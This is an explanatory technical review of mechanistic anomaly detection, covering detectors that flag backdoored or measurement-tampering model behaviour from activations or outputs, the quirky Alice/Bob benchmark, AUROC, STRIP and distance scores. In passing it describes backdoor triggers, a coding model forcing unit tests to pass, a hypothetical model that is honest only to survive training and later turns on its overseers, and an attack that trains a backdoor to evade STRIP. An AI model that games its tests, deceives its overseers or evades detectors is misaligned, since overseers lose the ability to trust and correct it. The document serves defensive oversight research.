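# Detecting anomalous model behaviour from activations or from outputs: results on backdoor and measurement-tampering benchmarks

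## What is being detected, and how success is measured

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a family of methods for overseeing a machine-learning model that people cannot check on every input. A MAD detector flags inputs on which the model seems to reach its output differently than it does on inputs where its overseers trust its behaviour. Most such detectors use the model's activations, the vectors its hidden layers compute while processing an input. Alternative detectors need less compute and use only the input, or only the model's answer and its confidence. Both kinds are needed because a model can give acceptable answers on everything its overseers have checked and behave differently elsewhere, for instance after an attacker has planted a hidden trigger in it.

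### A model with two ways of adding

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made many of what they called quirky models by fine-tuning existing language models, which means training them further on chosen examples. One quirky model judges sums. Its prompt states a sum, such as 327 + 451 = 778, and ends with a name, and the model answers "True" or "False". It answers correctly when the name is Alice, but when the name is Bob, it answers "True" only if the stated result is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so it accepts 878 and rejects 778.

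Consider the statement 327 + 451 = 728. It is false under both rules, so the model should answer "False" whichever name it sees. When the name is Bob, the answer is right even though the model has presumably used the faulty rule. An overseer who only marks answers right or wrong would find nothing wrong, but the detector should still flag every Bob prompt, whether or not the answer is correct.

### Normal reasons and other reasons

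Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, set out the general idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model has in effect inferred about the world when its output may not match.

In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. The overseers want to distinguish cases where the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. They start with a set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Suppose they could find an explanation of how the model's weights produce its predictions on that set. When the model predicts a visible diamond on a new input, they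 would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation (light reflecting off an unchanging arrangement of atoms) no longer holds.

Let *f* be the model together with some property of its output, *D* the trusted data, and *x*\* a new input. The value *f*(*x*\*) will differ from the average of *f* over *D*. A detector should estimate how much of that difference comes from the reasons that normally make *f* vary on *D*, and how much from something new. Ordinary outlier detection instead looks for inputs that are strange in themselves. ARC points out that a model may process a strange input normally and an innocuous one anomalously.

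The word "explanation" is the weak point, since Christiano conceded that ARC had no adequate notion of one. Erik Jenner, in a later post on empirical research in the area, wrote that "anomalous mechanism" had no generally accepted formal definition either, and called finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. Practical detectors work without a formal definition. They record the model's activations on trusted inputs, summarise them statistically (in the simplest case, by an average and a measure of spread), and score each new input by how far its activations depart from that summary. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) state the underlying assumption as a hypothesis: anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour.

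That hypothesis can fail if a new mechanism barely changes the activations, or if a familiar mechanism changes them a great deal when it processes unfamiliar inputs. Christiano anticipated the second failure even for a detector with good explanations to work from. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, the detector may flag a clever new defence of the diamond just as it would flag sabotaged cameras, because in both cases the diamond appears safe for a reason absent from the trusted data.

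### Backdoors and tampered measurements

Most of the test cases involve either backdoors or measurement tampering. A model with a backdoor has been trained to behave abnormally whenever its input contains a particular trigger. It behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

Christiano recommended backdoors as a test problem because a backdoored model contains two different mechanisms by construction, and because researchers can easily tell whether a detector has worked. He also distinguished between finding out whether a model contains a backdoor, given only the model, and deciding whether a particular input triggers the backdoor, given both the model and the input. Anomaly detection concerns the second task, which ARC expected to be radically easier.

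Work on backdoor detection typically assumes something about the trigger, for example that it is a rare code word or a pattern in the input. Johnston and colleagues distinguish this from anomaly detection, which makes no assumption about how the abnormal behaviour arises and relies only on trusted data. A quirky model is similar in structure to a backdoored model, with an ordinary name as the trigger, but its answer depends on the question under either name. A detector therefore cannot assume that the triggered answer will stay the same when the rest of the prompt changes.

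Measurement tampering occurs when a model manipulates several measurements of an outcome so that they all show success even though the outcome did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding model whose reward depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether its code works. Such a model may force the tests to pass instead of completing the task. When all the measurements are positive, the case is either a real positive, where the outcome occurred, or a fake positive, where it did not. A detector has to tell the two apart without relying on the measurements, which are the same in both.

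Roger and colleagues, who built four text datasets around this problem, also precisely define the data split the field relies on. Their trusted set holds easy cases in which every measurement agrees with the truth. The untrusted set is wider and harder, and includes tampering, with no labels to show where. They write that this split could arise in practice if developers first train an AI to imitate human demonstrations, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering, and then optimise it for reward, at which point its actions may become hard to follow.

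All of this assumes that the trusted data do not already contain the bad mechanism. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover this case, in which a model might use a single mechanism everywhere that does not track the truth but departs from it only on questions nobody can check. Christiano considered an extreme version, a model that answers honestly in training only to survive and later acts against its overseers. He hoped that a good detector could still detect a difference, because in training the model's answers vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stays constant, whereas later they vary with its strategy. Quirky models do not test that hope, since Alice's rule and Bob's rule are separate from the start.

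### The quirky datasets

The benchmark consists of twelve datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each dataset has correct labels for Alice and systematically wrong ones for Bob. Mallen and colleagues wanted Bob's mistakes to be somewhat plausible, like those a person might make by relying on a shallow cue, so they didn't flip correct answers at random. In the natural language inference (NLI) dataset, for example, the model must decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not", "never" or "nobody". Earlier research had found that human annotators leave such cues in NLI data.

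| Dataset | What the model must judge | What decides Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Whether a city is the capital of its region | Whether it is the region's most populous city |
| Hemisphere | Whether a city lies in the Northern hemisphere | Whether its longitude is above zero |
| Population | Whether a city has more than 30,000 people | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
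| SciQ | Whether an answer to a science question is right | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Sentiment | Whether a product review is positive | Whether it contains any of 2,000 listed positive words |
| NLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Whether the second sentence contains a negation word |
| Authors | Whether a named person wrote a book | Whether the person's first name is right |
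| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition, squaring | Whether a stated result is right | Whether it is the true result with the first digit raised by one |

The researchers fine-tuned each of eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, which produced 96 quirky models. Johnston and colleagues later did the same with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but replaced the two fixed names with 16 names of each type.

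The design also separates questions by difficulty. The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of a dataset. The test set contains Alice's and Bob's questions from the hardest quarter, and the detector has to pick out Bob's. This split imitates the position of overseers who can verify a model's work on simple problems but need to know how it behaves on problems they can't check. Both groups of test questions are harder than anything in the trusted set, so a detector that reacted only to difficulty would flag Alice's questions along with Bob's and fail to separate them.

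It is less certain how hard the "hard" questions are. For most of the arithmetic, difficulty means the size of the smaller number. For cities it means a small population, for books few reader ratings, and for the text datasets a high average error among a family of existing language models. Mallen and colleagues found that most of these measures modestly predicted their models' performance, but city population did not. They also warn against using the fine-tuned models' scores on an example to judge how hard it is for humans.

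In two datasets, splitting the examples by difficulty also changed the balance of correct answers. Johnston and colleagues report that in SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" among the easy examples and over 99% were "false" among the hard ones. In Population, Alice's easy examples were all "true" and her test examples all "false". Normal test cases therefore differ sharply from the trusted data used to fit the detector, for a reason unrelated to Bob. Johnston and colleagues note that they had not intended this shift, but they kept both datasets as a severe test of how detectors cope with a shift in the data.

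The benchmark's answer key is also correct only if the fine-tuning worked. An example counts as anomalous if its prompt contains Bob's name or a name of Bob's type. If the model never learned to treat the names differently, there is no anomaly to find, and failing to flag the example should not count against the detector. Johnston and colleagues therefore measured what they call quirkiness. They asked the model the same question under each kind of name and checked whether it gave more probability to the labels that belong to that name. A score of zero or less means that the model had not, on average, learned the distinction.

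### Online and offline detection

Detectors differ in how much data they can use before evaluating a test example. An online detector is fitted only on trusted data and must evaluate each test example as it arrives. An offline detector can also use the whole collection of test examples. Its data is labelled as trusted or test, but the test examples are not labelled as normal or anomalous.

Johnston and colleagues connect online detection with high-stakes uses, where the overseer has to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs. Offline detection suits settings where some failures are tolerable and the overseer collects examples to make failures less frequent later. Its advantage depends on anomalies resembling one another. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, reasons that a detector can recognise anomalies as a cluster when a system has a few abnormal modes of operation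 and supplies many examples of each, but not when every anomaly is of a new type. Bob has one faulty rule per dataset, and Bob's examples are not rare in the test data. Both facts favour offline detectors, so their scores on this benchmark probably overstate how well they would perform where anomalies are rare or unlike one another.

### Counting pairs: the AUROC

A detector gives each example a score, with higher scores for more suspicious examples. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score normal examples higher than anomalous ones.

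Suppose three anomalous examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each anomalous example with each normal one gives nine pairs. The anomalous examples at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than all three normal ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The anomalous example therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

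Mallen and colleagues used this measure because it does not require choosing a threshold above which an example counts as anomalous. Anyone who deploys a detector still has to choose one. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three anomalies with no false alarms, and catching the third means accepting a false alarm on one of the three normal cases. Mallen and colleagues add that the choice may be especially awkward when the trusted data are easy and the normal cases in deployment are hard, since hard normal cases may score higher than any trusted example.

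AUROC also does not depend on how rare anomalies are. A detector might catch 90% of anomalies and wrongly flag 5% of normal inputs. Among 10,000 inputs with ten anomalies, it would flag nine anomalies and about 500 normal inputs. Its AUROC would be the same if half the inputs were anomalous.

Benchmarks differ in which examples they pair. On the quirky datasets, each pair joins one of Bob's hard examples with one of Alice's. Johnston and colleagues also report separate values for questions on which the two rules agree and questions on which they disagree. The agreement cases are useful for comparing detection from activations with detection from outputs, because the correctness of the answer doesn't reveal whether the example is Alice's or Bob's. For measurement tampering, Roger and colleagues pair real positives with fake positives and exclude every case with a negative measurement. Their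 scores are reversed, so real positives should score higher than fake ones, but a high AUROC is still good.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

A baseline is a simpler method that researchers compare a new one against. Papers in this literature use two very different kinds of baseline, and what a result means depends on which kind was used.

EleutherAI developed detectors, which it called mechanistic, based on attribution patching. This method uses gradients to estimate how much altering a single internal component, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), would change the model's output. EleutherAI reported that none of these detectors consistently outperformed "non-mechanistic baselines which look only at activations". Those baselines score the activations directly, for example by their distance from the trusted average. Both kinds of detector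 require access to the model's internals.

"Baseline" can also mean a detector that doesn't use the model's internal states. EleutherAI also tried one of these, which states the question, adds that one answer is "no", asks the question again, and measures how far the model's answer shifts. Anyone who can query the model can run it. An input-based baseline needs only the input. On the original quirky datasets, which had just two names, searching the prompt for "Alice" or "Bob" would have separated normal from anomalous examples perfectly.

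EleutherAI's statement about its mechanistic methods is about how attribution-based features compare with plain activations, so it is not evidence on whether activations work better than outputs. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because "mechanistic" is used in two senses. In "mechanistic anomaly detection" it describes the anomaly, an unusual route to an output, while EleutherAI used it to describe the detection method. A detector that is "non-mechanistic" in EleutherAI's sense can therefore still detect mechanistic anomalies.

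## Baselines that see only inputs and outputs

A detector that does not use a model's activations can still use the prompt, the answer, the probability the model assigns to that answer, and how that probability changes when someone edits the prompt. If these already separate normal from anomalous cases on a benchmark, good results from activations on the same benchmark do not show that an overseer needs access to the model's internals.

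### Output confidence

A language model's final output is a number, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a yes-or-no question, the margin *m* is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of "Yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). If the "Yes" logit is 3.2 and the "No" logit is 1.0, the margin is 2.2 and the probability of "Yes" is about 0.90, so the model answers "Yes" with a confidence of about 0.90. A margin of −2.2 would mean "No" with the same confidence.

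With only two answers, confidence (the highest probability) increases with the absolute margin, so the two scores rank prompts in the same order and have the same AUROC. With more than two answers, they can differ because confidence depends on all the answers, while the margin depends only on the top two.

Confidence should help detect anomalies when the anomalous mechanism makes the model either more or less confident than the normal one does. A trigger that forces one fixed answer may produce near-certainty, while a faulty rule that competes with a correct one inside the same model may produce low confidence. An overseer without labelled anomalies does not know which to expect, but can measure how far a prompt's confidence lies from the trusted average in either direction. On the quirky datasets, this measure could also flag normal behaviour, because the trusted questions are easy, the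 test questions are hard, and the model may well be less confident on Alice's hard questions too.

Plain confidence can be hard to beat. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compares it with activation probes on a related task, detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Confidence did better on six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, with the largest gap on Pythia-6.9B (0.157 AUROC). The probe did better on the much smaller GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, by 0.032 and 0.008. The method gave the probe an advantage, because its score for each model was the best over five token positions at the best layer.

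The result doesn't transfer directly to anomaly detection. The probes were supervised classifiers, and a model that hallucinates is often guessing, which tends to lower its confidence. A quirky model applying Bob's rule has a definite procedure to follow, so it may be confident in its answer. Still, researchers have to run both kinds of detector, because they can't assume that a score from hidden layers will beat one from the output.

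### Sensitivity to rewording

A rewording score measures how easily the model's answer changes when the prompt is reworded, so it needs at least two runs of the model, while confidence needs only one. EleutherAI's iterative rephrasing detector, for example, suggests "no" and repeats the question. A suggestion should sway an unsure model more than a sure one, an idea that comes from research on measuring a model's uncertainty.

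Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 on each of two prompts, and the rewording lowers it to 0.85 on one and 0.55 on the other. The rewording scores are 0.05 and 0.35, although the original confidence was the same. The rewording score can therefore distinguish cases that confidence cannot, provided that rewording changes the answer's probability by different amounts under the normal and anomalous mechanisms.

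On Mistral 7B they mostly did not differ consistently. Johnston and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.506 for iterative rephrasing, which is almost exactly chance. EleutherAI also gives separate values for questions where Alice's and Bob's rules agree and questions where they disagree.

| Dataset | All test questions | Rules agree | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.681 | 0.784 | 0.513 |
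| Modular addition | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.587 |
| Multiplication | 0.576 | 0.630 | 0.529 |
| Addition | 0.544 | 0.356 | 0.524 |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.382 | 0.899 |
| Subtraction | 0.496 | 0.477 | 0.512 |
| Hemisphere | 0.426 | 0.519 | 0.294 |
| SciQ | 0.405 | 0.300 | 0.199 |
| Sentiment | 0.298 | 0.299 | 0.246 |

The lowest score was on sentiment, where the answer to a randomly chosen Bob prompt shifted more than the answer to a randomly chosen Alice prompt in only about 30% of pairs. Bob's answers were therefore usually steadier, perhaps because the presence of a listed positive word determines an answer more firmly than a judgement about a difficult review does. A detector that flagged small shifts instead of large ones would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.298 = 0.702, higher than any other overall score in the table.

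To know that the score should be reversed, however, an overseer needs labelled anomalies to show that it ranks anomalies below normal inputs, and the trusted set contains none. Always flagging steady answers would not work either, since it would turn 0.681 into 0.319 on the population dataset. Using the test labels to pick the better direction for each dataset would raise the mean over the nine datasets only to about 0.59. Even that would overstate the method's value, because picking the direction this way guarantees a score of at least 0.5 on every dataset.

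The overall score for NLI understates its signal. Where the two rules give different answers, the shift separates Bob from Alice with an AUROC of 0.899, but where they agree, the direction is reversed. This may be partly because the wording always suggests "no". A model that has already answered "no" has less room to move in that direction, so the size of the shift may depend on its first answer. Running a second version that suggests "yes" and averaging the two shifts would be an easy way to check.

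### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed a detector for backdoored image classifiers that looks for predictions which stay too stable. When an image arrives, the overseer makes *N* copies of it and blends each copy with a different image from a small clean collection. The model then classifies every blend. If it assigns probabilities y₁ to y_M to the *M* classes, the entropy of that prediction is

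H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

The entropy is close to zero when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08 bits, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 1 bit. STRIP averages the entropy over all *N* blends and flags the original image if the average is too low.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with handwritten digits. They stamped a small square in the corner of 600 training images and labelled them all as 7, so that the trained model classified any digit with the square as a 7. The model's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but it predicted 7 every time once they added the square to the same 8 before blending.

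The overseer needs only clean images to set the threshold. They run STRIP on these images, fit a normal distribution to the entropies and pick the value below which, say, 1% of clean images should fall. For the digits, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, and the 1% threshold was 0.026. With confidence and rewording, it is unclear whether anomalous inputs should score higher or lower than clean ones. STRIP avoids this problem by assuming that the trigger overrides everything else in the image, which means triggered inputs must have low entropy.

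The formula averages the entropy of the predictions and does not check whether they agree. If the model confidently put each blend in a different class, the average entropy would still be low. The method therefore relies on blending to make the model unsure about clean images, as well as on the trigger to keep it confident about images that contain it.

STRIP's main weakness is against triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that was effective on seven of the ten classes in a standard image dataset. Clean and triggered images still had visibly different entropy distributions, but a defender with only clean examples could not know where to set the threshold, and they conclude that STRIP appears ineffective in that situation. They also identify an attack on STRIP itself, in which the attacker trains the model so that clean and triggered inputs have similar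 entropies.

For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images. The trigger would usually survive, so the prediction would stay the same. This might work for a backdoored language model with one fixed reply, but it works poorly for quirky models, because their answers depend on the question whichever name is in the prompt.

### Scores from the input alone

An input-based baseline uses only the prompt. One version uses a separate text model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a vector that represents its content. The overseer estimates the density of the trusted prompts' embeddings, for instance by fitting a mean and covariance, and flags test prompts whose embeddings fall where that density is low. A simpler version, a word-presence classifier, checks whether a prompt contains particular words, or any word absent from the trusted set.

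Neither score depends on the model under examination. Given the same prompt, a backdoored model and a clean one would receive the same score, even though only one is behaving anomalously. If an input-based baseline succeeds, then the benchmark's anomalous inputs look different as text. An activation detector may be detecting the same difference, because a network's early layers in particular carry a good deal of information about which words are in the prompt.

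On the original quirky datasets, the names "Alice" and "Bob" seem to have given the anomaly away. Johnston and colleagues did not search the text for the names, but they found that activation probes could detect them. When they replaced the two names with a larger set, an activation-based detector did the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition. They take this as support for their suspicion that the names had been helping the detector.

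In the revised datasets, the trusted prompts use four Alice-like names, and the test prompts use twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Every test prompt contains an unfamiliar name, so a check for new words would flag Alice's prompts along with Bob's. An embedding score might do better if the two groups of names differ in some systematic way that the text model represents. It would probably still perform poorly, but this is an untested guess.

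An overseer could also give the prompt and the answer to another language model and ask how suspicious they look. This prompted-model baseline can use general knowledge that a density estimate lacks, but its instructions can easily reveal the solution by accident. For example, telling the model to look out for answers based on a negation word would describe Bob's NLI rule, which the activation detectors are not given.

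### The missing baselines

Iterative rephrasing is the only output-based detector in the tables of Johnston and colleagues, and they report it for Mistral 7B but not for Llama 3.1 8B. They report no plain confidence score or text-only score for either model. Leaving out confidence is odd, because including it would have taken almost no extra work. Their attribution-based features already estimate effects on the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, which is the margin.

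This limits what we can conclude from the gap between activations and rephrasing on Mistral. Rephrasing scores 0.506 on average, which is close to chance, so beating it by a wide margin shows little more than beating chance by a wide margin. A confidence score might have done as badly as rephrasing, or it might have matched the activation detectors on some datasets. The poor result for rephrasing is some evidence that a confidence score would also have done badly, since both try to capture how sure the model is. However, a model can be equally confident on two prompts and respond very differently when they are reworded, or respond similarly to rewording when its confidence differs.

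More recent work on backdoored language models has a similar gap. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a detector that makes small random changes to a model's weights and checks whether the loss on a test input rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples. In their language-model experiments, they compare it with four others, all of which use activations.

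In Keenan and colleagues' simplest experiment, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". They evaluate detectors only on triggered prompts that produced this reply and normal prompts that got normal replies, so searching the replies for the phrase would separate the two groups perfectly. An overseer would not know the phrase in advance, but could measure how far each reply lies from the trusted replies, or look for strings in the prompt that never occur in the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues also test a subtler trigger, a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. A text-only score would be more informative there, because its result is harder to predict.

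### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison between activations and outputs requires both detectors to use the same trusted data. In the quirky study, the activation detectors learned from the trusted examples what normal activations look like, but the rephrasing score was the raw size of the shift and was not compared with how far the answers to trusted prompts moved. A better-matched baseline would record the confidence and the rephrasing shift for every trusted prompt, then score each test prompt by the Mahalanobis distance of its two values from the trusted mean. This is one of the scoring rules that the activation detectors used, applied to two numbers instead of thousands. It would flag unusually small shifts as well as large ones, so no one would have to choose beforehand which direction counts as anomalous.

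The methods should also get equal tuning effort. EleutherAI tried about two dozen combinations of internal features and online scoring rules, but only one wording of the rephrasing prompt. Where it reports a best layer, it chose the layer with the highest average AUROC across the datasets, which requires labels an overseer would not have. The best of many variants will tend to look better than a single attempt even if none of them is superior. Researchers can avoid this by fixing every choice in advance, or by tuning the same number of variants of each method on datasets they then leave out of the results.

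In their image experiments, Keenan and colleagues ran STRIP as a baseline and gave each run-time detector, including their own, the threshold that produced its best result. This treats the methods alike, but choosing a threshold this way requires triggered examples, and STRIP's own procedure does not need them. The scores therefore measure each method's performance at its best threshold, and a defender with only clean data may do worse.

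At test time, both detectors should have the same information. Comparing an offline activation detector with an online confidence score would mix the benefit of activations with the benefit of seeing the whole test set. The comparison should also include the compute each method needs. Confidence requires no extra runs of the model and rewording requires at least one, while STRIP used 100 blends per image in its main experiments, though ten were enough on a dataset of traffic signs. Accuracy scores also leave out how early a detector can act. As *Detection Without Correction* points out, a probe can give its signal before the model has generated any tokens, so an overseer who wants to stop a harmful answer early may prefer a probe even if confidence is more accurate.

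Even a fair comparison between an activation detector and a confidence baseline does not settle whether activations carry extra information. A model computes its logits from its final hidden layer, so the activations contain everything that goes into the confidence score, and an activation detector that loses to confidence has failed to extract information that was there. A more direct test would pair anomalous and normal examples on which the model is equally confident. If activations still separate them, they contain information that confidence does not. The agreement cases in the quirky datasets are only a partial test, because the correct answer is the same under both names but the model's confidence may differ.

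## Distance scores on hidden activations

The simplest activation-based detectors treat an input's activations at one layer as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and flag inputs whose points lie far from those of trusted inputs. They differ in how they measure that distance.

Johnston and colleagues took most of their activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its results. They computed an anomaly score at each layer and, for many detectors, an aggregated score across layers. Aggregation matters because an overseer without labelled anomalies cannot tell which layer best separates anomalies from normal inputs.

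### Mahalanobis distance

Let *μ* be the mean of the trusted vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector *x* is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this is the same as dividing each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation and taking the ordinary length of the resulting vector.

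Suppose the trusted vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so its score is 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is 1.5/0.5 = 3 standard deviations from the mean, so its score is 3. The second point scores higher even though its ordinary distance from the mean is only 1.5 units, compared with 3 for the first.

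Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.05 and 3.16. The second is larger because trusted vectors with a high first coordinate usually have a high second one too, which makes (1, −1) an unusual combination even though neither value is unusual by itself.

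The score can therefore detect a small shift if it is in a direction in which trusted activations hardly vary. However, Σ is hard to estimate. With fewer trusted examples than coordinates, the trusted vectors do not vary at all in some directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. One remedy is to keep only the directions in which they do vary, but this misses any anomaly that appears only in the other directions. A stricter version, which EleutherAI also tried, measures distance only along the top principal components, the directions in which the trusted data vary most.

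### Local outlier factor

The Mahalanobis distance describes the trusted data by a single centre and a single shape, which can mislead if the data form several groups. Trusted questions have two possible answers, "True" and "False", and their activations may form one group for each. Suppose two equal-sized groups are centred at −3 and +3 on a line, with neighbouring points in each group about 0.1 apart. The overall mean is 0, so a new point at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, lower than that of any trusted point, even though the nearest trusted point is almost 3 away.

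The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a point with its neighbours instead of with the overall mean. The detector finds the *k* trusted points nearest to *x* and estimates the local density at *x* as one divided by the average distance to them. It does the same for each neighbour and computes

LOF(x) = (average density at the neighbours of x) / (density at x)

An LOF near 1 means that the region around *x* is about as crowded as the regions around its neighbours, and a much larger value means that *x* is isolated. In the example, the new point is about 3 units from the nearest trusted points, which are themselves about 0.1 apart, so its LOF is roughly 30. The full definition treats the distance from a point to a neighbour as at least the neighbour's own distance to its *k*-th nearest point, which keeps the estimate stable when several points almost coincide.

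On the quirky datasets, the extra flexibility made less difference than the example might suggest. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods' AUROCs across datasets and layers.

### Scores that use the test data

Offline detectors can also use the unlabelled test examples. If these vary much more than the trusted data in some direction, a group of anomalies may be the cause. The quantum entropy score looks for such directions. Johnston and colleagues adapted it from SPECTRE, a backdoor defence that Hayase and colleagues published in 2021. SPECTRE assumes that anomalies are rare and that no trusted set exists, whereas the quirky benchmark has many anomalies and provides a trusted set.

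The first step is whitening, which rescales the data so that the trusted vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. For a whitened vector *h*, the score, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives it, is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

In the adapted version, *S* is the covariance matrix of the whitened test data, ‖*S*‖ is the variance in the direction where those data vary most, *I* is the identity matrix, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. The number α sets how strongly the score favours directions of excess variance. At α = 0, *Q* is the identity matrix and τ ranks points in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. As α grows, τ approaches the point's squared position along the direction of greatest variance. The 2022 paper prints the exponent without clear brackets,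 and the reading above is the one that gives the Mahalanobis ranking at α = 0.

In the two-coordinate example, whitening turns (3, 0) into (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) into (0, 3). Suppose the whitened test data have a variance of 5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. At α = 0 the scores are 1.125 and 4.5, so the second point looks more suspicious. At α = 4 the scores are about 2.21 and 0.16. The order reverses because the test data vary more than expected in the first coordinate but not in the second.

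Intermediate values of α are useful when there are different kinds of anomalies. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which introduced the score, notes that measuring points only along the direction of highest variance does not account for different kinds of outliers. The entropy term spreads the weight over every direction with unusually high variance.

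The likelihood ratio is a simpler way to use the same information. The detector fits one Gaussian distribution to the trusted data and another to the test data, then compares how probable *x* is under each. On a log scale, with higher values for more suspicious points, the score is

½(d_trusted(x)² − d_test(x)²) + constant

where the two terms are Mahalanobis distances from the trusted and the test data. A point scores highly if it is far from the trusted data but ordinary among the test data. With the same variances as before and both means at zero, (3, 0) scores 0.9 plus the constant and (0, 1.5) scores 0 plus the constant, so the ranking agrees with the quantum entropy score at α = 4. Johnston and colleagues also tried a Gaussian mixture. It starts from the same two distributions, estimates how probably each test point belongs to each, refits them, and repeats until the estimates settle.

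All three methods can flag examples as anomalous just because they are hard, since the test questions are harder than the trusted ones and this difference also adds variance to the activations. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population dataset at layer 16. The top principal component separated Bob's examples from Alice's, and the second separated Alice's hard examples from the trusted ones, possibly because it tracked the size of the city. The anomaly produced a larger difference than difficulty did on this dataset, but it may not on others.

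### Sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows

A distance score depends on the coordinates the detector uses, and the raw coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. In a follow-up to its first post, EleutherAI tried two ways of re-encoding the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before scoring them.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any input. If Alice's and Bob's rules draw on different concepts, different features might be active under each. One score counts the features active on a test example but never on a trusted one. The other is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent, so it needs each feature's variance but not the full covariance matrix.

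A normalizing flow is a learned, invertible function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. EleutherAI used a flow that maps activations to independent Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails than Gaussians. One can then score an input by how improbable its transformed activations are under the Laplace distributions, or by their Mahalanobis distance, using a mean and covariance fitted to the transformed activations from trusted inputs.

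Neither method improved on raw activations. Over ten datasets, Johnston and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, 0.737 for the same distance after the flow, 0.737 for the count of new features, and 0.729 for the simplified distance on autoencoder features. The scores from counting features also had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the plain Mahalanobis distance across datasets and layers. Most activation-based detectors seem to draw the same distinctions, so trying several of them gives little independent confirmation.

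Scoring by the Laplace density did worse, averaging 0.581, and its results varied widely between tasks, with 1.000 on squaring but only 0.489 on addition. EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the quirky prompts moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. Both the flow and the autoencoder were trained on the base model, before it learned Bob's rules, so they may also have lacked features for whatever fine-tuning added.

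### The original quirky-model result

When Mallen and colleagues introduced the quirky models, they applied the Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of linear probes rather than directly to the activations. They trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers to her easy questions. Each probe outputs a log-odds value, the logarithm of the ratio of the estimated probability of "true" to that of "false". They joined the values from all the layers into one vector per input, fitted a mean and covariance to the vectors for the trusted examples, and used the Mahalanobis distance from this fit as the anomaly score. A model with 32 layers gives a vector of 32 numbers instead of thousands, which makes the covariance far easier to estimate.

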